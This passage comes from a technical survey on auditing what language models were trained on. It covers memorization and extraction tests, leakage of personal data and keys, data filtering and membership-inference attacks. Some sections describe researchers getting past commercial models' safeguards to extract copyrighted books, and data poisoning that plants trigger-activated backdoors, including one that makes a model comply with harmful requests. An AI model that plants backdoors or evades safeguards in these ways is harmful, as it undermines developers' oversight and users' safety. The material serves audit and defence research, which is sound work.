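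Suppose the secret is a letter that ends "Please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any questions", and the auditor gives the model the first five words. A model that never trained on the letter might give each of the other seven words a probability of 80%, so it would complete the sentence in about 21% of attempts. If a model that did train on the letter would complete it in 25% of attempts, a correct completion raises the probability of membership only from 50% to 54%.

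The key is such strong evidence because it is unpredictable. Only the random characters count, so an auditor should ignore any fixed letters that mark who issued the key. The evidence holds only if the prompt doesn't contain the key and the model can't look it up online. Short secrets are much weaker evidence, since a model has about a 1% chance of producing a random six-digit code by chance at least once in 10,000 attempts.

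Ordinary prose is harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the chance of a coincidence from the size of an alphabet. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, which Cooper and colleagues released in July 2026, replaces this rule of thumb with a measurement:

1. Collect N control passages that the model cannot have trained on, from the same kind of source as the candidate and of the same length.
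2. Give the model the opening of each passage and compute the probability that it continues with the true ending. This probability is the passage's score.
3. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, and calculate p = (count + 1) / (N + 1).
4. Claim memorization only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

The reasoning is the same as in the ranking test for canaries, but the guarantee is weaker in practice because the auditor can only match the controls to the candidate as closely as possible, while a canary's alternatives come from the same random draw as the canary itself.

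Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calculated from the newer passages, was 1.84%. A study that looked only at training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization. When the test required the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single newer passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

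The controls date from 2024 and the training passages from 2021 to 2023, so the comparison has the same weakness as earlier tests on old and new Wikipedia articles. The true false-positive rate may therefore be higher than stated. Cooper and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on how well the controls match the training passages.

Their comparison shows that asking a model to repeat a passage given in the prompt is not a valid test of memorization. A chat version of the model succeeded for 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of the others, because it could copy the text from the prompt without having memorized it.

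### Exposure

For random secrets, the comparison can be much cleaner. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called *exposure*, which shows how much a model helps someone guess a secret. The tester inserts a random string into the training data, trains the model, and ranks the string by probability among all the strings that could have been drawn:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

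Here |R| is the number of possible strings, and the most probable string has rank 1. In one experiment the inserted string was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9. The inserted number ranked first, so its exposure was the maximum. The second-ranked number, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less likely.

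Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the string. A string that had no effect on the model has about a 1 in 2ᵉ chance of reaching an exposure of at least e, so an exposure of 10 occurs by luck about once in a thousand cases. Carlini and colleagues also showed how to estimate exposure by scoring a sample of the possible strings and fitting a curve to the results.

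A user may never come across a secret that has high exposure. In the experiment with the nine-digit number, the inserted number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. Someone who always took the most likely next character would have gotten the first digit wrong. Someone who already knew part of a secret could do better. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. Given the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest.

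Google used exposure to test Smart Compose, which it had trained on millions of users' emails to suggest how to finish a sentence. The researchers inserted random phrases into the training data between one and 10,000 times. The model showed no sign of memorizing the rarest phrases. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, meaning the phrase was roughly 1,000 times more likely than an alternative but still far too unlikely to extract. By contrast, a small translation model completely memorized a phrase after four insertions.

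Researchers still use exposure; *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), for example, applies it to models that predict people's movements. An outsider can't insert strings into a finished model's training data, but could rank a real random key against made-up keys in the same format, much as Rossi and colleagues did with hashes. This requires access to log-probabilities and precise knowledge of how the key was generated. Unlike a random key, a diagnosis or a home address has no set of equally likely alternatives to rank it against.

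### Counting the attempts

The usual completion test has the model pick the most likely token at every step. This gives a yes or no from a single attempt, so it doesn't measure how many attempts a user would need to extract a text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found that the test also misses texts that ordinary random sampling easily extracts.

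In their example, the largest Pythia model predicted the first 36 tokens of an ending correctly but ranked the true 37th token second, so always picking the most likely token made the model diverge permanently from the text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole ending, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

They call a text *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing its ending at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Requiring at least one success with probability p gives:

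n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

The probability p_z is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p_z is about 0.5%, and a user needs 446 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor with log-probability access can calculate both numbers from one query, but an auditor with text-only access has to make the attempts.

The acceptable number of attempts depends on the text. A thief can check a guessed card number elsewhere, so even one success in a thousand attempts may be dangerous. Extracting a paragraph of a novel at the same rate is less serious.

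### Flagged texts that would not come out

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the texts that a membership inference attack flags most confidently are also the easiest to extract. Their paper, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, is an earlier version of their LiRA study. They used a 140-million-parameter model that had made one pass over about 7 million texts, and took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, of which 713 were actual members.

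The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The training text that was easiest to extract had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so a user would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. They found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to membership inference and how easy it was to extract.

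*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves that a low risk of membership inference doesn't guarantee a low risk of extraction, or vice versa. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. If training raises the probability of a random string from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, the increase is enormous, but the model is still very unlikely to output the string. A famous passage may already have a high probability because it is quoted elsewhere, so training on one more copy changes little, yet the model readily recites it. A developer therefore can't use a failed membership attack to show that a model won't leak secrets.

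The 230,000 figure does not apply to larger models, because the model in the experiment was tiny by current standards and larger ones reproduce much more of their training text. The experiment also covered only the texts at the top of LiRA's ranking. LiRA compares the target with reference models, so it gives a low rank to a text if many near-copies have made it predictable to all of them. Such a text may be the easiest to extract. The experiment still shows that an attack can correctly identify members that a user has almost no chance of extracting.

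### Books in open-weight models

Books provide the clearest evidence of how much text larger models can store. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Every ten characters through each book, they took 50 tokens as a prompt and counted the next 50 as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing them from that prompt.

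Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from just the first few words. An average over all 200 books would have hidden these cases, so an auditor asked about one document needs to test that document.

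The 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues used matched comparisons to find the lowest probability that still shows memorization. It paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a book by the same author published after the model's cut-off, such as *The Hunger Games* (2008) with *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025). After removing quotations from older works, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score of any passage in the newer book.

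For the 70-billion-parameter model, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The share of each older book above its threshold was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorization. Each threshold comes from a single comparison book, so these shares have no certified false-positive rate. But the result doesn't depend on passages near the threshold, since the first three shares were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% at a threshold 100,000 times higher.

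Much of this text would take too many attempts for any user to extract. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text *extractably memorized* only if it passes the matched comparison and the model produces it within a realistic number of attempts.

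An auditor needs the weights or log-probability access to detect the rest. The distinction also matters less for a model with published weights, because anyone who has them can compute a passage's probability directly instead of waiting for it to appear by chance.

### Books in commercial models

Developers of commercial models add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models with text-only access. They counted only long stretches that matched the book closely. These were the results of one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

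| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to find the maximum, so the table does not rank them. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. All four models are now more than a year old, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

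Another study reported even broader recovery. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books and then testing them on others, 81 in all. It reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid for three main reasons:

- **Short matches:** the measure counts any run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, it gave between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.
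- **Hints in the prompt:** each prompt contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, including names, events and sometimes exact phrases. A capable model could rebuild short runs of words from that.
- **No unseen books:** the study did not apply the same procedure to books published after the models' cut-offs. In a different control, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

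Cooper has co-written competing measures of book memorization, but the objections hold regardless. The experiment still found real memorization, since some single outputs matched a book for hundreds of words, up to about 460. Coincidence or hints in a summary can't plausibly explain a match that long. But the study can't establish what share of each book the models had memorized.

Memorization of famous books is also a poor guide to memorization of private text. Many websites copy or quote *Harry Potter*, while a private letter may appear in the training data only once. A leaked document is more comparable to a famous book if many sites have reposted it.

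### Personal details and keys

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the Pile. Each model was given up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and checked for whether it produced the item exactly. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model's rate was nearly 20% for email addresses but at most 5% for phone numbers.

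They do not report the rate for comparable details outside the training data, so some of the 13.6% could be correct guesses. If a page gives the name Jane Doe and the website acme.com, a model may suggest jane.doe@acme.com without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much such guessing matters, using three multilingual models and text in 32 languages.

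The largest of these models, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. By Luo and colleagues' measure of overlap, the prompts in successful cases already contained on average about 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number. In failed cases, the averages were 50% for email addresses and 18% for phone numbers. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

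One study concludes that earlier work greatly overestimated the leakage of personal data. The criticism is fair for tests without controls, but the study's near-zero leakage rate applies to three models that recited little to begin with. Removing every guessable email address also removes any that a model had memorized. An auditor could distinguish guessing from memorization by testing invented people whose names and employers follow the same patterns, and checking whether the model completes real addresses more often than invented ones.

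Those tests start from known details, but an auditor can also collect a model's outputs and look for secrets among them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 times with an empty email header. The replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages in the model's training data. The researchers could confirm this because they had the training data. Models also invent addresses that look real, so outputs in the right format are weak evidence of memorization on their own.

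Access keys raise the same problem. They get into training data when programmers accidentally leave them in public code. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) reports extracting between 395 and 698 "plausible" secrets from each of five code models. A plausible key has the right format, but it may never have existed. An auditor could search public code for the key or ask the company that issues such keys, but it would be improper to test it by logging in. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) says that memorization of secrets by closed models is still largely unexplored.

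### When nothing comes out

A model may have memorized a secret even if it does not output it. The company may run a filter that blocks the text after the model generates it, or may have trained the model to refuse. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 produced the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue. The 4.0% in the table therefore measures how much the researchers obtained, not how much the model had stored. Such safeguards protect users' secrets while they work, but a different prompt, later training or a change in the filter could undo them.

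The auditor may also have stopped too soon. If a secret comes out once in 1,000 attempts on average, an auditor who makes 1,000 attempts will miss it about 37% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the chance per attempt is below about 0.3%, but only for that prompt and those settings. Even a much smaller chance can matter for a widely used product. At 1 in 100,000, a million similar requests would produce the secret about ten times.

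A prompt can fail to draw out a memorized secret because it differs from the text that came before the secret in the training data. An auditor who knows a patient's diagnosis may not know the wording of the note that contained it. A test for exact matches would also miss a model that revealed the diagnosis in other words.

Auditors can look for secrets they don't already know about by sampling thousands of a model's outputs. This may turn up a few, as it did with the Enron addresses, but it covers only a tiny fraction of what the model could output. Auditors who find nothing can report how many outputs they checked and what they looked for, but they can't conclude that the model has memorized no secrets.

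### Testing without giving the secret away

Checking a commercial model for a secret may mean sending the secret to the company that runs it. If the company keeps the prompt or uses it to train later models, the audit could cause the leak it was meant to detect. The company could also block that one string, so that the model passes the test but still outputs other secrets.

An extraction test can check for a memorized secret without sending the secret itself to the model. The auditor sends only the words that came before it and compares the output with the secret on a separate computer. But the preceding words may be private too, especially in a medical record, and leaving some out makes the test less likely to succeed.

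Measuring exposure is worse in this respect, because the auditor has to submit the secret itself for scoring. Hiding a real key among 999 invented ones helps little, since anyone who reads the company's logs would have only 1,000 keys to try instead of 7 × 10³⁵. The simplest remedy for a key or password is to cancel it before the test, because a cancelled key works just as well for testing what the model memorized. This remedy isn't available for private facts such as a diagnosis.

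Cryptography offers a partial solution if the company cooperates. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a procedure in which the auditor and the company agree on a large set of queries and the company computes the model's answer to every one. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers without revealing which ones, so the company can't tailor its answers to the test.

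The secret would still have to be in the agreed set. For a four-digit code, the set could include all 10,000 possibilities and reveal nothing. But no company could compute answers for every possible 20-character key, and there is no complete list of possible medical notes. If the model's weights are downloadable, the auditor can run the whole test on a private computer without sending the secret to anyone.

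## Checking for dangerous training data

An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained a model on illegal images, on documents planted to corrupt the model, or on material that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Black-box tests are much worse at showing that such material was absent than that it was present.

### Why absence is hard to show

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 published papers on a hazardous subject and runs a pooled test on them at a false-positive rate of 5%. If the attack has an AUC of 0.58 on single papers, the test has 80% power only when the developer trained on at least 27% of the papers. If the developer trained on 100 of them, the test will fail to detect it about 77% of the time. A real test would probably do worse, since the better attacks on OLMo 2 had an average AUC of 0.50 on academic papers.

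A clean result would also apply only to the papers tested. No auditor has a complete list of dangerous texts or the right to hold all of them, and a good list would itself be dangerous if it leaked.

Even a perfect membership test run on a complete list of dangerous documents would not rule out dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn the same material from textbooks, harmless papers or another model's output. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

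### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall once people had downloaded them. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

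Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

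The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, about 83% of the 57.2 points it would have risen without the cuts. Skill at ordinary programming may carry over to hacking, or the filter may have missed a lot of security material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it may have kept whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training.

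Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can measure how well the released model hacks. Moonshot's own hacking test is internal, but outsiders can use other tests. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated K3's hacking ability from a benchmark of 41 exploit tasks and warned that the estimate had a wide confidence interval. A score of 81% on 41 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is larger than the 9.5-point effect of the cuts.

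More tasks would shrink the margin, but measuring the effect of the cuts also requires the version of K3.1 Pro trained without those cuts, which Moonshot has not released. K3 can't replace it, because K3.1 Pro also had far more reinforcement learning than K3 did.

Checking the removal itself is even harder. K3 is also open-weight, so an auditor could use it as a reference model to look for security articles whose loss fell unusually far between K3 and K3.1 Pro. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2, a similar comparison with the checkpoint from just before mid-training had an AUC of only 0.603. Training on ordinary code would probably also lower the loss on security articles, and K3 may already have been trained on many of them. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, notes that the model's documentation does not disclose its pre-training datasets.

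Reinforcement learning leaves an auditor even less to test, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and there may be no fixed text whose loss the auditor could compute. An outsider with the weights can therefore establish that K3.1 Pro is good at hacking, but can't verify that Moonshot removed the data it says it removed.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering had a much larger effect in an experiment on biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

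1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the training data and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pre-training documents.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and picked out the ones to remove.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had caught, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Much of that was presumably harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than miss something.

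O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original questions are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

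The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps, did not bring them up to the level of the unfiltered one. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defence the researchers tested.

Attackers with better methods might need less fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026), a later study of the same problem, cites evidence that stronger settings can make a safeguard much less durable than first reported. It tunes the attacker's learning rate and measures how much fine-tuning it takes to match an unfiltered model.

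The subject probably explains much of the contrast with Kimi. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer of coding models can't remove. The two models also differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject. But the contrast fits the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

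### Capability tests as evidence of filtering

If a developer says it has filtered out a whole subject, a capability test can check the claim with far more statistical power than membership inference. Many documents on a subject teach overlapping facts, so a model trained without any of them will fail questions on it. Membership inference relies on a faint trace of each document's wording. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses would score about 25%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an auditor could easily distinguish it from one that gets half of them right.

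But a model can also score low because it is weak in general, or because the developer trained on the material and suppressed the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with *circuit breaking*, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

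An auditor with the weights could use this as a test. If harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the model must have learned it earlier. If it doesn't, filtering is more likely but not certain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers knowledge of a subject into particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete them later. *DETER* describes the result as robust to adversarial fine-tuning. The original experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish, so nobody yet knows how well the method would hide dangerous knowledge in a large model.

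| What the developer did | Material in the training data? | Score on the subject | Score after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | Yes | High | High |
| Filtered the subject out | No | Low | Low |
| Filtered it out, but the model learned it from harmless sources | No | High | High |
| Trained on it, then applied circuit breaking | Yes | Low | High |
| Trained on it, then deleted the weights that held it | Yes | Low | Probably low |

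A model can also score low because of another developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at exploits because Moonshot had trained it largely on output from Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, an auditor can't infer from K3's low score what Moonshot itself filtered.

Some filters also make it unclear whether a document counts as training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted content often sits inside harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. If the developer keeps a dangerous passage but excludes its tokens from the loss, the document is still a member of the training set, even though the model was not trained to predict that passage.

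Few developers make claims precise enough to test in any of these ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### Poisoned documents

*Data poisoning* means planting documents in training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants a *backdoor*, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

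Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, from 6 billion tokens up to 260 billion for a standard run. The planted documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

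A test that pools weak signals can't find so few documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set had about 260 million documents, and one in a million was poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing a poisoned document, and an outsider can't sample the training data anyway. Suppose the auditor instead collects 100,000 suspicious documents from the web, 250 of which were used in training. With an attack whose AUC is 0.58, the test would need about 12 million documents with the same share of members to have 80% power.

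Pooling results across texts works when a model has trained on a large share of them, but a few hundred documents are enough to create a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text the model also trains on. Benchmark contamination is easier to deal with in this respect because exposure too slight to detect may also be too slight to raise the score much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training small models on ten copies of a test set made almost no difference to their scores.

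The poisoned documents may still leave a strong trace. Wei and colleagues could detect a random string in a 176-billion-parameter model once it had occurred about 90 times, and the trigger appears in all 250 poisoned documents. An auditor who knew the trigger could test for the backdoor by putting the trigger in a prompt. But the auditor doesn't know it, and the model behaves normally without it, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor.

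Some methods search the weights for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorized poison examples and looks for phrases they have in common. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing such methods when the auditor has the weights but not the training data.

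Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, so they did not show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished commercial model. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also poisoned fine-tuning data to teach a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

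### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery of illegal training data came from examining a public dataset, without querying a model. The dataset, LAION-5B, contained more than five billion links to images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B included known images of child sexual abuse. Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations verified more than 1,000.

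Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not lawfully go looking for such images. He described how his team worked around this in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023):

1. The team took the links that the dataset's own labels marked as most likely to be explicit. It sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team never downloaded the images.
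2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, to rule out errors.
3. It used LAION's numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find similar ones, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
4. It compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from a US child-protection organization.

Each step required access to the dataset. Even with it, the team found that about 30% of the links they checked were dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more of the dangerous images than Thiel could find. He told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the dataset was open, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees.

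An auditor with access only to the model would have needed the illegal images themselves to run a membership test. Testing whether the model could generate abuse images would not have settled whether it had trained on them. Thiel pointed out that image models are good at combining concepts, so one trained on lawful pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images without having trained on any. Generating such images to test a model would also be a crime in many countries.

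### Whether auditors should ignore where an ability came from

Because outsiders can learn so little about training data, an auditor could reasonably decide to test only what the model can do. For weapons, the harm comes from the help a model gives, whatever the source of its knowledge. A capability test measures that help more directly than a membership test, often works with text-only access, and requires no hazardous documents. It also covers knowledge that the model picked up from harmless texts. Moonshot's model, for example, solves 81% of exploit tasks even though Moonshot removed its hacking data, and a regulator who knew only about the removal might have expected a much weaker model.

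A poisoned model can pass every capability test that doesn't include the trigger. Training on illegal images is itself wrong, even if the model can't reproduce them. The source of an ability also matters to a developer deciding what to leave out of its next model's training data, so Moonshot's comparison of versions trained with and without the excluded data is useful.

A low score on a capability test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A filtered model may do much better once it can search the web, although a person who can find the same pages may gain little from the model's help.

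For biological, chemical and cyber risks, a capability test is still the better choice for an outside auditor because it measures something close to the harm. An auditor who reports a low score should say what methods they used to try to raise it, how much fine-tuning they did, and whether the model had access to documents or a search tool.

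## What further access would add

Capability tests measure what a model can do but do not show what data the developer trained it on. To find that out, an auditor usually needs more than the model's text output.

| Access | What the auditor could do with it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of supplied text | Run the order test, dataset inference and canary rankings on a commercial model | How the model would have scored a text without training on it |
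| Weights | Use internal signals, fine-tune the model, and test secrets in private | The same |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Compare the model before and after a stage of training | Whether the text itself or similar texts caused a change |
| A search tool over the corpus | Find and count exact copies | Paraphrases, and anything missing from the index |
| The corpus itself | Look for paraphrases, illegal images and poisoned documents | Whether the developer trained on this corpus and nothing else |
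| A verifiable record of training | Check that the declared data produced the weights | Small hidden additions, and reinforcement learning |

### Log-probabilities

An auditor without access to log-probabilities can partly compensate by sampling. Yi and Li's *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probability of a text from the model's continuations. On open models, this method matched or beat many attacks that use the real probabilities. On commercial models, it identified 42.0% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 5%. Outsiders have no confirmed list of members for those models, so this figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose their test texts.

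If sampling works this well on ordinary prose, real log-probabilities would mostly reduce the number of queries needed there. Log-probabilities matter more for random strings, because the ranking test for canaries depends on differences like that between a probability of one in a billion and one in a trillion, which no realistic number of samples can distinguish.

### Weights and internal signals

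Several attacks published in 2026 use signals that only someone with the weights can compute. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the *gradient*, which gives the size and direction of the change that training on a text would make to each weight. A text that was already in the training data should produce smaller changes, concentrated in fewer weights. The attack summarizes these changes as a set of numbers and trains a small classifier on known members and non-members.

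*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others before it. The attack measures how these weights vary from layer to layer, and how they shift when the attacker drops words, replaces words or adds unrelated text at the start. It also learns from labelled examples.

On WikiMIA, the gradient attack had an AUC of 0.96 against LLaMA-7B, and the attention attack reached 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But a blind classifier does about as well on WikiMIA.

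Both teams also tested their attacks on Duan and colleagues' data from the Pile. Against the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the gradient attack scored 0.65 on Wikipedia, slightly below Min-K%, and 0.57 on general web pages. The attention attack scored 0.73 on Wikipedia and 0.71 on web pages. These may not be matched comparisons, because the plain loss attack scored about 0.9 on GitHub code in both papers, far above anything Duan and colleagues found on their main test sets. Both teams therefore probably used the more heavily filtered version of the data, which mostly fails the blind check.

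On that version, a blind classifier had an AUC of 0.58 for Wikipedia, so the attention attack's 0.73 may include a real trace of training. It may also reflect differences in topic or style that a word count misses, since the attack learned from examples in the same test set. Against a smaller Pythia model, each of the three ways of altering the text gave an AUC of only 0.61 or 0.62 on Wikipedia, but combining them gave 0.74. This gain is surprisingly large for such similar signals and needs independent replication on properly matched data.

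An auditor of a closed model has no labelled examples, so they would also have to train the classifier on some other collection. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.66 when they trained their classifier on research papers and tested it on WikiMIA, and 0.68 when they trained it on WikiMIA and tested it on research papers.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.90 and 0.9998 for an attack that changes the weights slightly to make a text *less* likely, then measures how far the model's internal state moves. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the models to memorize the members, and the non-members were questions about later events or questions paired with wrong answers. A model can distinguish the correct capital of France from a wrong one without having trained on either question-answer pair, so this was not a matched comparison.

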